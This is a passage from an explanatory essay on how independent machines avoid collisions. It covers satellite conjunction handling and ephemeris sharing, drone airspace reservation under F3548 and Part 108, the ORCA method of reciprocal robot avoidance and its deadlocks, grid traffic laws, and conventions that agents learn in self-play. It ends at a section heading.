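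The data showed no danger before the other satellite moved. With the 200-metre error used above, the chance of a collision is practically zero for a predicted miss of 9 km and about 1 in 830 for one of 57 metres. The error term accounts for imprecise tracking and drag from the thin upper atmosphere, but not for another operator's decision to change course.

In the second case, in August 2026, STARLINK-2140 received an updated warning only 30 minutes before the pass. That was too late to use its electric thrusters, which push gently and must run for a long time. The satellite instead turned its body and solar panels edge-on to present the smallest possible target, and the two passed 134 metres apart. By the formula above, halving the combined radius cuts the collision probability to a quarter, so the turn was worthwhile, but the distance between them was luck. SpaceX said that the other operator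 could have prevented the close pass by announcing its manoeuvre. That seems right, since a few hours' notice had been enough in the first case.

SpaceX also reported that in 2026 its satellites had encountered about 650 manoeuvring satellites from other operators, and that operators shared predicted paths for only about half of them. Over six months it counted about 164,000 close approaches, or some 900 a day, less than four hours after an unannounced manoeuvre. It acknowledged that not all of these were dangerous, but if any of the manoeuvres had created a risk, Starlink would have lacked the information to avoid the other satellite.

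How alarming the 164,000 figure is depends on how close two satellites must come for an approach to count. Payload reports that Kayhan Space, a tracking company, finds 120,000 to 150,000 conjunctions in a typical 72 hours, almost as many as SpaceX's total for half a year. The 164,000 are better understood as occasions when Starlink was relying on outdated information than as near misses. Payload also reports that only 3–4% of operators share their ephemerides openly, far below SpaceX's figure of half. Both can be right, because SpaceX's figure is a share of satellites rather than operators, and some operators may share data with SpaceX but not with everybody.

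### Why some operators stay silent

According to SpaceX, some operators don't share their satellites' trajectories because they want to protect commercial information, and others because they cannot get their government's permission. Digi24's *SpaceX critică operatorii care lansează sateliți, dar nu le dezvăluie traiectoria* reports that the company mainly blames Chinese operators. But UA.News' *SpaceX calls for data sharing after dangerous Starlink close approaches* mentions that Starlink vice president Michael Nicolls presented a chart showing that some American, European and Japanese operators also failed to share. Nicolls pointed out that no global treaty or standard requires them to. Amazon, which is building a rival constellation, said it had no problem with sharing.

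An operator also loses little by staying silent. When SpaceX can't reach the operator of a satellite on a dangerous path, it moves its own satellite. Other operators' satellites manoeuvred to avoid Starlinks fewer than 20 times in six months, not counting manoeuvres made under agreements with SpaceX. The silent operator has the same advantage as Schelling's person with the broken receiver. The arrangement works only if Starlink detects every manoeuvre in time, which it failed to do in August.

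SpaceX is an interested party. It owns about two-thirds of the active satellites in low Earth orbit and wants to launch up to 100,000 more Starlinks, plus as many as a million satellites for computing. If the danger comes from operators that don't publish their plans, SpaceX's own growth looks less like the problem. A duty to publish would also add little to its work, since it already updates its ephemerides every hour. Its Stargaze page doesn't name the other operator in the 9 km case, so readers can't compare the two sides' accounts.

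China complained about SpaceX in a 2021 note to the United Nations, which The Space Review quotes. It said that Starlink-1095 had descended from about 555 km to 382 km in May and June. China then moved its space station on 1 July to avoid a possible collision. As in SpaceX's own complaints about others, the operator could not tell what a manoeuvring satellite would do next.

Scientific American's *Satellites Used to Have Months to Avoid Collisions* describes the CRASH Clock, a measure by independent researchers Aaron Boley and colleagues that estimates how soon a collision would become likely if satellites stopped avoiding one another. According to the article, that time has shrunk from months to days. This supports SpaceX's claim that avoidance has become essential, but the researchers attribute the change to large constellations, and SpaceX's Starlink is by far the largest.

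### When both satellites dodge

Even operators who publish everything can move into each other's way. Suppose satellite A is due to pass 50 metres above satellite B, and each operator wants a gap of about 1 km. Drag gradually lowers satellites in low orbit, so operators tend to favour dodges that raise them. If only A rises by 1 km, they pass 1,050 metres apart. If only B does, it passes 950 metres above A. If both do, they still pass 50 metres apart. The next ephemerides would show the new conflict, but both operators might respond by raising their satellites again.

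ESA's *Predicted near miss between Aeolus and Starlink 44* (2019) describes an encounter in which only one satellite moved, though this was due as much to chance as to agreement between the operators. SpaceX was lowering Starlink 44 through the altitude of Aeolus, a science satellite, to test how to take a satellite out of orbit. The US Air Force had warned that the two might come close on Monday 2 September 2019. *SOS SOS SOS* (2019), from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives a timeline. ESA contacted SpaceX on Wednesday 28 August, and SpaceX did not plan to act. By Thursday evening the collision probability had passed ESA's threshold of 1 in 10,000. ESA decided on Sunday to move Aeolus and began firing its thrusters on Monday, 48 minutes before the pass.

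SpaceX's decision made sense at the time. According to its statement, quoted by GeekWire, the estimated collision risk on 28 August was only about 1 in 50,000. It later rose to roughly 1 in 600, but a bug in SpaceX's paging system kept the on-call operator from seeing the later messages. ESA took SpaceX's earlier reply to mean that Aeolus should move. If the operator had seen the new estimate on Sunday night and moved Starlink 44 without telling ESA, the two manoeuvres could have cancelled each other out. SpaceX said it would have coordinated with ESA, but the two teams were communicating by email over a weekend. ESA warned at the time that manual avoidance would become impossible as the number of satellites grew.

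In March 2021, NASA and SpaceX agreed in advance which satellites would move to avoid a collision. Astronomy's *Who has the right of way in space?* explains that Starlink satellites move, either on their own or on command, while NASA's hold their course so that the two don't accidentally steer into each other. Because the rule depends only on who owns each satellite, both sides can apply it identically even if they disagree about the probability of a collision, whereas ships that measure an angle differently may collide.

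Having NASA always yield would also have prevented double dodges, but there were reasons to choose SpaceX instead. Starlinks can manoeuvre autonomously, according to NASA's text of the agreement, and NASA wanted its science missions to operate without interruption. The burden on SpaceX is small, because encounters with NASA must be a tiny share of the manoeuvres it makes anyway. SpaceNews lists further terms, including a week's notice of each Starlink launch and initial orbits that stay at least 5 km from the International Space Station.

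Agreements between pairs of operators don't scale well, because seventy operators would need 2,415 agreements to cover every pair. Carnegie Endowment (2022) observed that, just over a year after signing, NASA itself seemed to consider this kind of ad hoc arrangement insufficient.

SpaceX has a more flexible arrangement, which it calls "time-domain deconfliction", with some operators whose satellites pass through Starlink's orbits. The visiting satellite is responsible for moving while the encounter is still far off, and Starlink takes over as the closest approach nears. Starlink can therefore see what the visitor did before deciding whether to manoeuvre too, and it still has time to dodge if the visitor's thruster fails. The operators have to agree on the handover time, and the visitor must stop manoeuvring at that point because a late dodge could cancel out Starlink's.

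Satellites can also settle by message which one will move. NASA tested this with Starling, a group of four small satellites that plan their own manoeuvres. SpaceX built a screening service where operators submit their satellites' planned paths and one operator can formally accept responsibility for moving. In the test, Starling accepted responsibility, planned a manoeuvre by itself and avoided a close approach with a Starlink satellite. Operators currently arrange this through calls and emails, and planning a manoeuvre can take several days. The test involved a single willing partner, so it didn't cover the case where both operators decline. A service of this kind would need a default rule for who moves in that case.

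### The first days after launch

A new satellite may not appear in anyone's forecasts for a while. On 12 December 2025, one of nine spacecraft launched by a Chinese rocket passed about 200 metres from STARLINK-6079 at an altitude of 560 km. *SpaceX says a near-collision with Chinese satellite shows how crowded orbit has become* (Thubron, 2025) quotes Nicolls as saying that, as far as SpaceX knew, nobody had coordinated with existing satellites.

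The rocket's operator, CAS Space, replied that it chose its launch times to avoid known objects, and that the encounter happened nearly 48 hours after the satellites separated from the rocket. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell, an independent satellite tracker, called the reply reasonable. heise online's *Dangerously Close* says the company denied responsibility on the grounds that the satellite's own operator was in charge by then. Nicolls did not say which of the nine satellites was involved.

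Both companies' accounts can be true. SpaceX's filing describes a gap of a day to several weeks between the end of the required launch screening and when the US military has catalogued the new satellites and can screen them. A near miss 48 hours after separation falls within that gap. The launch company has finished its work by then, and the satellite's operator may not yet have published a path. SpaceX releases its own satellites at about 300 km, where there is little traffic, and uploads their predicted paths (ephemerides) within hours. Another operator could close most of the gap by arranging a temporary catalogue number before launch and publishing its satellites' paths equally fast.

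### A shared traffic service

SpaceX offers its own screening service free to all operators. The company has more than 31,000 cameras in orbit, which give it the best view of other satellites near its own. But a commentator in Aerospace America calls it irresponsible to depend on any single system for tracking, and wants disagreements between independent systems to stay visible. If every operator uses the same system and it gets a satellite's position wrong, they will all plan around the same error.

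The US Commerce Department runs a public alternative, the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS), which is meant to take over from the military the job of warning civilian operators about close approaches. By August 2026, according to Oktenli, it had 70 pilot users with more than 11,345 satellites, and ten national governments had accounts. Starlink alone had more than 11,000 satellites by October, so if SpaceX is one of the 70, the other 69 have very few of these satellites. The system's future has been uncertain, and in July 2025 the space industry warned that reduced support for it would endanger commercial and government satellites.

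TraCSS warns operators, who still decide whether to move and which of them moves. Oktenli argues for common rules about who has accepted responsibility for moving, for what period, and when that responsibility expires, but he doesn't want a shared alert to become an automatic order.

Oktenli is also concerned that one fleet's manoeuvre could invalidate another's forecast and prompt a second manoeuvre, creating new conjunctions. Suppose each manoeuvre leads on average to *m* more. One manoeuvre then produces a total of 1/(1 − *m*), including itself, which is about 1.1 if *m* is 0.1, 2 if *m* is 0.5 and unlimited if *m* reaches 1. Nobody has shown that *m* is close to 1, and Oktenli does not claim that a cascade is inevitable. Published plans keep *m* low because an operator can check a new path against everyone else's before choosing it. Where half the manoeuvring satellites are missing from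 the data, the operator can check against only some of their paths.

### Reserving airspace for drones

Delivery drones fly low, mostly below 400 feet, where air traffic controllers don't separate them. The standards body ASTM International has published a specification, F3548, that lets the companies' software keep them apart. A planning service describes each flight as one or more blocks of airspace, each with an outline on the map, a lower and upper height, and a start and end time. The standard's term for this description is *operational intent*. Two plans conflict only if they overlap in area, height and time together, so one drone can cross another's route a few minutes later or well above it.

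Reserving a route in blocks leaves more room for other drones than reserving it all at once. A drone flying 10 km at 20 metres per second is in the air for 500 seconds. If its operator reserves the whole route for the whole flight, every point on it is closed to others for 500 seconds. If the operator divides the route into ten equal blocks and reserves each for the 50 seconds the drone takes to cross it, plus 30 seconds either side, each block is closed for 110 seconds. However, the drone then has to keep closely to its schedule.

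Each company's service keeps the details of its own flights. A shared index records which service has plans in which area. To file a plan, a service looks up the area in the index, gets the other services' plans for that area and checks for overlaps. Two services could do this at the same time, find no overlaps and file conflicting plans. F3548 prevents this by giving each plan a version code. The index accepts a new plan only if the service supplies the current codes for all the plans around it. If company A's plan goes in first, company B won't have A's code, so the index rejects B's plan, and B has to fetch A's plan and check again.

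The index determines which plan came first, so the two companies can't disagree about the order the way two machines at the gap could. Between flights of equal priority, the plan already on file normally stands and the later one has to change. A regulator can give higher priority to some flights, such as medical or police flights. These flights may take airspace that another plan already occupies, and the operator of the lower-priority flight then has to change its plan.

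First come, first served rewards companies for booking early and reserving more airspace than they need. A company could reserve large blocks for a whole afternoon and cancel most of them later. Each plan would be valid, but competitors would have to fly around airspace that nobody was using. Regulators could discourage this by limiting how early and how much a company may reserve, or by publishing how much of its reserved time each company uses.

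A plan also helps only while the drone follows it. If wind pushes a drone out of its block, its service should notify the services managing nearby flights so that the operators of those flights can reroute or land. For encounters that develop too fast for this, a drone needs its own avoidance system, such as the small-drone version of ACAS X.

Rival companies have used this kind of system for everyday deliveries around Dallas. In July 2024 the FAA authorised Wing and Zipline to fly there in shared airspace, beyond the sight of their pilots and without observers on the ground. CAPA's *Skyways receives 'first of its kind' authorisation from FAA* mentions the Dallas approval as a precedent for later long-range flights. Dallas is good evidence that competitors will exchange plans when their permission to fly depends on it, but weaker evidence of safety, since a lack of collisions means little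 while drones rarely meet. The number of filings the index rejected and the number of times drones left their blocks, per thousand flights, would be more informative.

### Who yields under Part 108

These measures keep drones away only from other drones whose operators take part. A crop-spraying aircraft or a balloon has no operational intent. Under existing US rules, small drones must yield to every crewed aircraft. Without special authorisation, the remote pilot must also keep the drone in sight, which is one way to spot crewed aircraft nearby. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Badgi (2026) expects such flights to transform emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics.

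Under the proposal, right of way would depend partly on whether an aircraft broadcasts its position. Many aircraft carry ADS-B Out, a radio that does this about once a second. Drones would yield to any aircraft broadcasting with ADS-B Out or a cheaper portable device. They would also yield to any aircraft that is taking off or landing, flying in the controlled airspace around busy airports, or flying over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere at low altitude, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast would have to yield to drones.

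The FAA's case rests largely on weight and cost. A drone can pick up broadcasts with a small, cheap receiver, but to detect a silent aircraft it needs radar, cameras or microphones, which are expensive and use up power and payload. Most crewed aircraft stay above 500 feet except near airports, so encounters with silent ones should be rare. Part 108 would also give pilots a reason to start broadcasting, because silent aircraft would lose right of way. In orbit, by contrast, silent operators in effect have right of way because Starlink moves for them.

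Groups representing private pilots and agricultural aviators objected that pilots can't yield to something they can't see. Even if a pilot could spot a metre-wide drone from 600 metres away, which is optimistic, a crop-spraying aircraft flying at 60 metres per second would cover that distance in ten seconds. FAA guidance allows 12.5 seconds for a pilot to see another aircraft, recognise the danger and get out of the way. The crop-spraying pilot is also watching for power lines. If the drone can't detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting their position, neither will take avoiding action, and the rule would determine who was at fault after a collision without making one less likely.

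Pilots also consider it unfair that established users must buy equipment to make room for a new business. Some gliders, balloons and older aircraft have no electrical system to power a standard transmitter. Cheap portable transmitters would answer much of this objection if the FAA accepted them. Britain has subsidized these devices for its pilots, and a similar scheme in the United States would probably cost far less than fitting every drone with radar. Until nearly everyone has one, though, drones that fly over farmland in the spraying season need a way to detect aircraft that aren't transmitting, or an agreement with local pilots about when to stay away.

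The proposal would require operators to use a service that compares their flight plans with those of other drones, so the method from Dallas would become routine. The final version was due by 7 December 2026, and the White House was still reviewing it on 3 December, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). The right-of-way provision could still change. In Aviation Week's *Waypoint*, industry officials describe the rule as a starting point for large-scale commercial drone flights.

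## Avoidance rules that robots can follow without talking

Drone operators around Dallas can check one another's plans in a shared index. Two robots from different suppliers that meet in a hospital corridor usually have no such index, and each may be able to measure only the other's position and motion. Designers can still build a convention into the avoidance program, so that each robot accounts for the other's response when it calculates how to move.

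### Why two careful robots swerve back and forth

Many avoidance programs start from the *velocity obstacle*, the set of velocities that would make a robot hit another within a given time if the other kept its present velocity. The program treats its own robot as a point and adds that robot's radius to the other's, so two discs with a radius of half a metre become a point and a disc with a radius of one metre. It then subtracts the other robot's velocity from its own. If the point, moving at the resulting velocity, would reach the disc within the given time, the robot's original velocity is in the obstacle. On a chart of all possible velocities, the obstacle is a cone with a rounded tip. The robot picks a velocity outside the cone, usually the one that takes it most directly towards its goal.

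Suppose robots A and B are this size and drive towards each other on parallel lines 0.4 metres apart, each at 1 metre per second. Each is slightly to the other's left. When they are 10 metres apart, they will pass in five seconds. Their centres must be 1 metre apart by then, so the gap has to widen by 0.6 metres, which takes a sideways speed of 0.12 metres per second.

If only A dodges, it moves right at 0.12 metres per second and the two just clear each other. If both robots run this program, both move right at that speed, which is twice what they need. At the next calculation, each robot finds that the other's movement alone will widen the gap enough, so both go back to driving straight. That puts them back on a collision course, so both swerve again. If they recalculate every half-second, each swerves out and straightens up five times before they pass. They don't collide in this idealised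 case, but they waste energy and their paths are hard for anyone nearby to predict.

*Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation* (van den Berg, Lin and Manocha, 2008) explains why the robots keep swerving. If A's velocity is dangerous given B's, then B's is equally dangerous given A's. So once B has switched to a velocity that is safe against A's old one, A's old velocity is safe again, and A returns to it if it leads more directly to its goal. The robots keep swerving even though they chose compatible sides from the start, unlike two people on a pavement who sidestep back and forth because they haven't agreed on which side to pass.

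### Half the change each

To fix this, each robot averages its present velocity with one that would be safe if the other robot did nothing to avoid a collision. In the example, each robot moves to its own right at 0.06 metres per second. Over five seconds each shifts by 0.3 metres, so the gap grows from 0.4 metres to exactly 1 metre.

To see why this works in general, let *a* and *b* be the robots' present velocities. Let *p* be a velocity that would keep A safe if B carried on, and *q* one that would keep B safe if A carried on. The new velocities are (*a* + *p*)/2 and (*b* + *q*)/2, and the difference between them is

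½[(*p* − *b*) + (*a* − *q*)].

The first bracket is the relative velocity if only A dodged, and the second is the relative velocity if only B dodged. Both are safe, and if both velocities pass on the same side, their average is safe too. This is because the relative velocities that pass a disc on one side are all those beyond a straight line, and the average of two points beyond a line is also beyond it. If the robots choose opposite sides, the average can land in the middle of the cone.

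Robots A and B, running the same program, choose the same side if each makes the smallest velocity change that avoids a collision, because their changes are equal and opposite. The swerving also stops, because each robot's forbidden cone now depends on the average of the two velocities, and equal and opposite changes do not alter that average. A's old velocity therefore stays forbidden, so A does not return to it.

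In 2011, van den Berg and other colleagues published a refined version called Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA). Let *u* be the smallest change that takes the relative velocity *a* − *b* out of the velocity obstacle, and let *e* be an arrow of length 1 pointing straight out of the obstacle at the place where it leaves. A may choose any velocity *v* for which

(*v* − *a* − ½*u*) · *e* ≥ 0,

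and B may choose any velocity *v* for which

(*v* − *b* + ½*u*) · *e* ≤ 0.

The dot product measures how far the arrow in brackets reaches in the direction of *e*. Each condition permits the velocities on one side of a straight line, a region called a *half-plane*. Subtracting the second condition from the first shows that the new relative velocity lies on or beyond the edge of the obstacle, whichever permitted velocities the robots pick. Each robot can therefore take the permitted velocity closest to the one it prefers.

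In the example, *u* has a length of 0.12 metres per second and points almost exactly to A's right. If A keeps its forward speed, it must move right at 0.06 metres per second or more, and B must do the same to its own right. A robot with several neighbours has a half-plane for each and looks for the best velocity that lies in all of them, which a computer can find very quickly. In a dense crowd, the half-planes may have no velocity in common, and ORCA then picks the velocity that violates them least.

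### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds if each robot knows the other's position, velocity and shape, can change to its new velocity immediately, and can rely on the other to make half of the change needed to avoid a collision. Robots often encounter machines that don't make their half of the change.

Suppose B doesn't react, perhaps because it is following a fixed route. A's share of the correction covers only half of the missing 0.6 metres, so A is still on course to be 0.3 metres short. Each later calculation corrects half of what remains. With ten calculations in five seconds, A ends up less than a millimetre short. If A first detects B two seconds before they pass, it has time for only four calculations, and the robots overlap by nearly 4 centimetres, which a modest safety margin would cover. Reciprocal avoidance is therefore slower when the other robot doesn't react, but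 it still works if A detects B early enough.

A partner with a different rule is more dangerous. If B's supplier has programmed it always to dodge to its left, B has to cross A's line and end up 1 metre beyond it, a total of 1.4 metres. B moves half of that, 0.7 metres, to its left, while A moves 0.3 metres to its right. Both moves are in the same direction, so the robots end up on the same line, centre to centre. This happens whatever the starting gap, because when the robots choose opposite sides, B's half-share is always larger than A's by exactly that gap. This is the mismatch from the corridor game, even though each program makes a sensible calculation. Recalculating may not help, because A is now heading for B's exact centre, where dodging left and dodging right are equally good.

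Van den Berg and colleagues also allow unequal shares, as long as they add up to one. A robot with priority might make a quarter of the change while the other robot makes three-quarters. If both robots are programmed to take priority, each makes a quarter, and together they make only half the change at each calculation. If each makes the whole change, they start swerving again.

### Standoffs at a doorway

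Two robots approaching each other exactly head-on in open space can pass if both are programmed to dodge to the same side, for example each to its own right. In a doorway wide enough for only one robot, neither has room to dodge, so both can only slow down.

ORCA limits how fast the robots can approach each other, so that closing the gap would always take at least a set time. If this time is two seconds and the robots start 3 metres apart, their combined speed can be at most 1.5 metres per second, and this limit falls in proportion as the gap shrinks. If they approach at the limit, the gap after *t* seconds is 3e^(−*t*/2) metres. After ten seconds they are 2 centimetres apart and barely moving, and although they never collide, neither gets past the other.

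Other avoidance methods can stall in the same way. In *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*, Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019) studied robots that use *control barrier functions*, which limit each robot's commands so that its safety margin never falls below zero. They described a standoff as a balance between the pull towards each robot's goal and the push of the safety limit. The number of cases to analyse grows roughly exponentially with the number of robots. They used the analysis to design a way out of such standoffs and tested it on real robots.

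Robots from different suppliers may still get stuck in this balance. *The Before, During, and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) reports that symmetric starting points and goals lead to a standoff, and that giving the robots different controller settings may not be enough to prevent it. Different settings change how hard each robot pushes, but they don't determine which one goes through the door.

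### Ways to break the tie

Under a right-hand rule, robots give way or move round one another in a fixed direction. They don't need to exchange messages, but the rule doesn't account for which robot is in a hurry. In *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games*, a survey of how robots get through doorways, hallways and crossings, Chandra, Singh and colleagues (2025) point out that a fast robot with low priority may have to brake suddenly. The rule can also produce unfair results and longer routes.

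Priorities can determine which robot goes through a door first, but a fixed order may not suit the space. *Concurrent-Allocation Task Execution for Multi-Robot Path-Crossing-Minimal Navigation in Obstacle Environments* (2025) describes a simulation of eight robots heading for a narrow gap between two large round obstacles. Under a fixed order, they jammed at the entrance and stayed there. When the program could reassign their places, they crowded together at first, then formed a line and went through.

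"First come, first served" adapts better, but it can cause congestion when several robots arrive at once (Chen and Chandra, 2025, *LIVEPOINT*). Auctions let robots bid for priority, so an urgent delivery can go first, but they require the robots to exchange messages. The TCAS tie-break also requires communication, because it relies on the addresses that airliners transmit.

Random movement can break a standoff without messages or an agreed rule. If two stuck robots each back away with a probability of one-half every five seconds, exactly one backs away in half of the rounds, so the standoff lasts ten seconds on average. In a quarter of the rounds both back away and have to start again, and on a crowded floor they may reverse into others. In open space, a smaller random nudge may be enough to break the symmetry, but random changes tend to lengthen the robots' paths.

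Some systems use reciprocal avoidance most of the time and switch to a joint plan when robots get stuck. In one such system, which combines ORCA with a path-planning program, a robot's low average speed triggers the switch. The robots nearby share their positions and goals, and each calculates a plan for the whole group. Because they all use the same information and program, they arrive at the same plan without a leader. According to Chandra and colleagues, this raised the success rate from 15% to 99% in some tests.

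*Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar switch for robots that have learned to avoid one another through trial and error. One of the tests for a standoff checks whether a robot and its neighbour have both slowed down and the neighbour is making no headway. Checking both robots helps because a robot that is only waiting for a moving neighbour doesn't need a joint plan. The plan covers only the robots involved, so the rest carry on as before. These systems still need communication and a common program, but only for the few seconds it takes to clear a jam.

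### Robots with different programs

Most published tests leave out encounters between robots running different methods, which matter most for rival suppliers. Chen and Chandra report that their method, LIVEPOINT, had no collisions or standoffs in simulated doorways and intersections, where ORCA and other standard methods failed. LIVEPOINT detects a risky symmetry from the robots' positions and velocities, then slightly adjusts their speeds. But all the robots in each team ran the same method, so the results are little guide to what happens when a LIVEPOINT robot meets an ORCA robot.

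Other large tests are also limited to robots that share one avoidance method. *Safe and Efficient Social Navigation through Explainable Safety Regions* (2025) describes 10,000 simulated runs with 20 robots each. Hardly any runs ended in a standoff when one distance setting was at most 0.1 metres, so the researchers allowed values up to 0.5 metres when they studied standoffs. A single setting can therefore greatly affect how often standoffs occur, even when the robots share a program.

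A limited search found no measurements from 2025 or 2026 of collisions and standoffs among robots running different avoidance programs. The survey by Chandra and colleagues suggests that such work is at least uncommon. It sorts methods into two categories by how robots cooperate, and both assume that all the robots run the same algorithm. The robots have the same goals and costs in one category and different ones in the other.

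A useful test would send robots running two avoidance programs through the same doorway, vary the share of robots running each, and count standoffs as well as collisions.

### Laws for a grid of robots

In reciprocal avoidance, robots calculate a response each time two of them meet. Designers can also restrict what every robot may do, so that robots meet less often or their meetings have predictable outcomes. Shoham and Tennenholtz call these restrictions *social laws*. They gave a preliminary account in *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1992) and the full version in *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995).

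A project at Stanford planned to put about 100 mobile robots in a new building, each programmed by a different member of the department. No programmer could plan for every encounter, and if the robots had to negotiate each one, they might do little else. If every programmer kept their robot to the right of the path, the robots would avoid head-on collisions without negotiating.

Keeping right doesn't settle what happens at crossings, so Shoham and Tennenholtz worked out complete traffic laws for an *n*-by-*n* grid, like the aisles of a warehouse. At each step a robot can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring square. A move normally takes one unit of time, but the first move after a stop takes *c* units, where *c* is more than 1. Robots collide if they are in the same square at the same time.

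A simple traffic law for robots on a grid sends them all round one closed loop without stopping. The loop passes through every square, going up the right-hand column and back down in a zigzag. The robots can't collide because each one enters a square just as any robot ahead leaves it, and they don't need sensors. But a robot that needs to reach the square directly behind it has to go round almost the entire grid.

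A better law assumes that robots can detect others one square away. It lays a coarser grid of one-way streets over the original grid, with neighbouring streets running in opposite directions. At junctions, the first robot to arrive goes first, and in a tie the robot travelling along a column has priority. A robot may turn only a few times before it leaves the streets for the block that contains its destination. Shoham and Tennenholtz warned that a rule of just giving way to the right would soon have led to standoffs.

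A robot enters a block at one corner, waits near the far end of the first row, and then takes any shortest route to the opposite corner that passes through its destination. Each step brings it one square closer to that corner. If two robots are crossing the block, the one that started earlier is always closer to the corner, so they are never in the same square. Under this law, each robot can choose its own route without negotiating with the others.

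The table shows how long a robot takes to reach a destination 400 squares away on a grid with 400 rows and columns, if *c* is 1.5. It leaves out smaller delays, such as those at junctions.

| Law | Sensors needed | Time to arrive |
|---|---|---|
| No other robots | None | 400 |
| One loop through every square | None | Up to 160,000 |
| One-way streets, with a wait in the block | One square | About 1,200 |
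| One-way streets, without the wait | One square | About 600 |
| Shared circuit with a free choice of route across the grid | None | At most 1,600 |

The results for one-way streets assume relatively few robots, roughly the square root of *n*, or about 20 here. The shared circuit can handle closer to *n*. A robot can switch off its motor during the long wait, so over long distances it uses hardly more energy than it would alone. Without the wait, the time depends mainly on how quickly a robot can restart. Shoham and Tennenholtz concluded that better acceleration might be worth more than a sophisticated communication system.

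### When a robot breaks down

These guarantees assume that every robot obeys, and Shoham and Tennenholtz left open what happens if some don't. In the simple loop, a robot that stalls will be hit by the one behind, which has no sensors. On the one-way streets, each robot detects the stopped one ahead and stops too, until the street is full. This prevents collisions, but the robots behind the stalled one can't reach their destinations. The laws also don't deal with fixed obstacles. *Determination of social laws*, a later paper on the same approach, notes that Shoham and Tennenholtz designed them by hand for a grid with no obstacles.

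When a robot breaks down on a warehouse grid like Ocado's, stopping every robot is expensive. *No Need to Stop the Fleet* (2026) proposes closing off only a "dead zone" around the fault and having affected robots follow a common counter-clockwise escape manoeuvre. If the edge of the zone is *p* squares long, the manoeuvre takes a robot at most *p* squares from where it planned to be. Two robots can therefore end up as much as 2*p* squares closer together than planned, so they cannot collide if their plans keep them at least 2*p* + 1 squares apart. For a zone with an edge of 8 squares, that distance is 17 squares. Such wide spacing limits how many robots can work on the grid, and the guarantee covers only one dead zone at a time.

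### Why good laws are hard to find

Shoham and Tennenholtz also asked whether a computer could find such laws. In their general model, a law bans certain actions in certain states. The designer lists the states that agents must always be able to move between, such as standing at a loading bay or a charger. A law is *useful* if an agent in any listed state can reach any other by a lawful plan that is certain to work, whatever the other agents lawfully do. The law must therefore ban enough actions to keep other agents from spoiling the plan, while still allowing the actions the plan needs.

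Finding a useful law is *NP-complete*. A computer can check a proposed law quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

The proof shows that a method for finding laws could also solve a famous type of logic puzzle. The puzzle lists conditions such as "*x* or *y* or not *z*", and the solver must make each letter true or false so that every condition holds. In the matching law problem, an agent has to pass through a row of states, one for each condition. At the state for the condition above, it can try an action called "*x*", but the action moves it forward only if the law bans the action called "not *x*". Banning "not *x*" is therefore like making *x* true. The ban lets the agent move forward at states where it can use "*x*", but may block it at states where it needed "not *x*". A law that lets the agent reach the end of the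 row gives a solution to the puzzle.

A computer can try every combination of 20 possible bans, since there are only about a million, but 100 possible bans give about 10³⁰ combinations, which is far too many to try. Designers therefore can't expect a general tool that quickly produces a useful law from a description of any set of machines.

Designers need to find a law only once, before the robots start work, so a slow search may be acceptable. The result also concerns the hardest cases. People can sometimes find a good law by insight and then prove that it works, as Shoham and Tennenholtz did for the grid.

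Designers can also make the problem easier by simplifying the machines. The search is fast if a robot's state divides into a few separate parts, such as its location and the position of its arm, and only a few laws affect each part. Guaranteeing travel between fewer places can help too. Shoham and Tennenholtz showed that, for agents with few possible actions in each state, the search is fast if the list of guaranteed destinations is short and fixed, the plans between them are short, and those plans always pass through the same states. Dropping any of these three conditions makes the problem NP-complete again. A warehouse that guarantees travel between a dozen stations along short, fixed routes may therefore be much easier to design for than one that guarantees travel between all its squares.

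A law designed in advance may stop being useful when new kinds of robot arrive, so Shoham and Tennenholtz asked whether agents could instead settle on a law by trial and error.

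## Conventions that machines learn

The simplest way to let machines find a convention by trial and error is to have them practise together. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, show the drawback with a game in which two players who can't communicate each choose one of ten levers. Both score 1 if they choose the same lever and 0 if they don't. A learning program starts by choosing at random, then favours the levers that have scored. When it practises with a copy of itself, a lever scores exactly as often as the copy chooses it. If the copies happen to choose one lever slightly more often, it scores slightly more often, so they choose it even more, until they choose nothing else and have a convention that nobody wrote.

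A second developer who runs the same program will also get a convention that works perfectly, but probably with a different lever. If the two developers' agents meet, they choose the same lever one time in ten. More practice with its own developer's agents won't help either agent, because it already gets a perfect score with them.

Researchers use *self-play* to mean both an agent's practice with copies of itself and its score with the partners it trained with. To measure *cross-play*, they train several groups separately and pair agents from different groups. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes a grid with one row and one column for each training run. The diagonal holds the self-play scores and the other cells hold the cross-play scores. A large gap between the two averages means the agents depend on private habits. In the lever game, the self-play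 average is 1 and the cross-play average is 0.1.

### Nearly perfect with partners, hopeless with strangers

Much of the research on zero-shot coordination, or coordinating with a stranger at the first meeting, uses the card game Hanabi. Players work together to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Each player can see everyone's cards except their own. Players share a limited number of hints, each of which points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one number. Playing three cards out of order ends the game.

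Hints are scarce, so agents that practise together attach extra meanings to them. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of an agent hinting "blue" to tell its partner to play the first card from the left.

Hu and colleagues trained twelve Hanabi agents with one of the best methods of the time, using four network designs and three runs of each. With their training partners, the agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25, so a developer who tested only those pairings would have rated the method nearly perfect. When paired with agents from other training runs, they averaged 2.52. In one of these pairs, an agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

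### Other-Play

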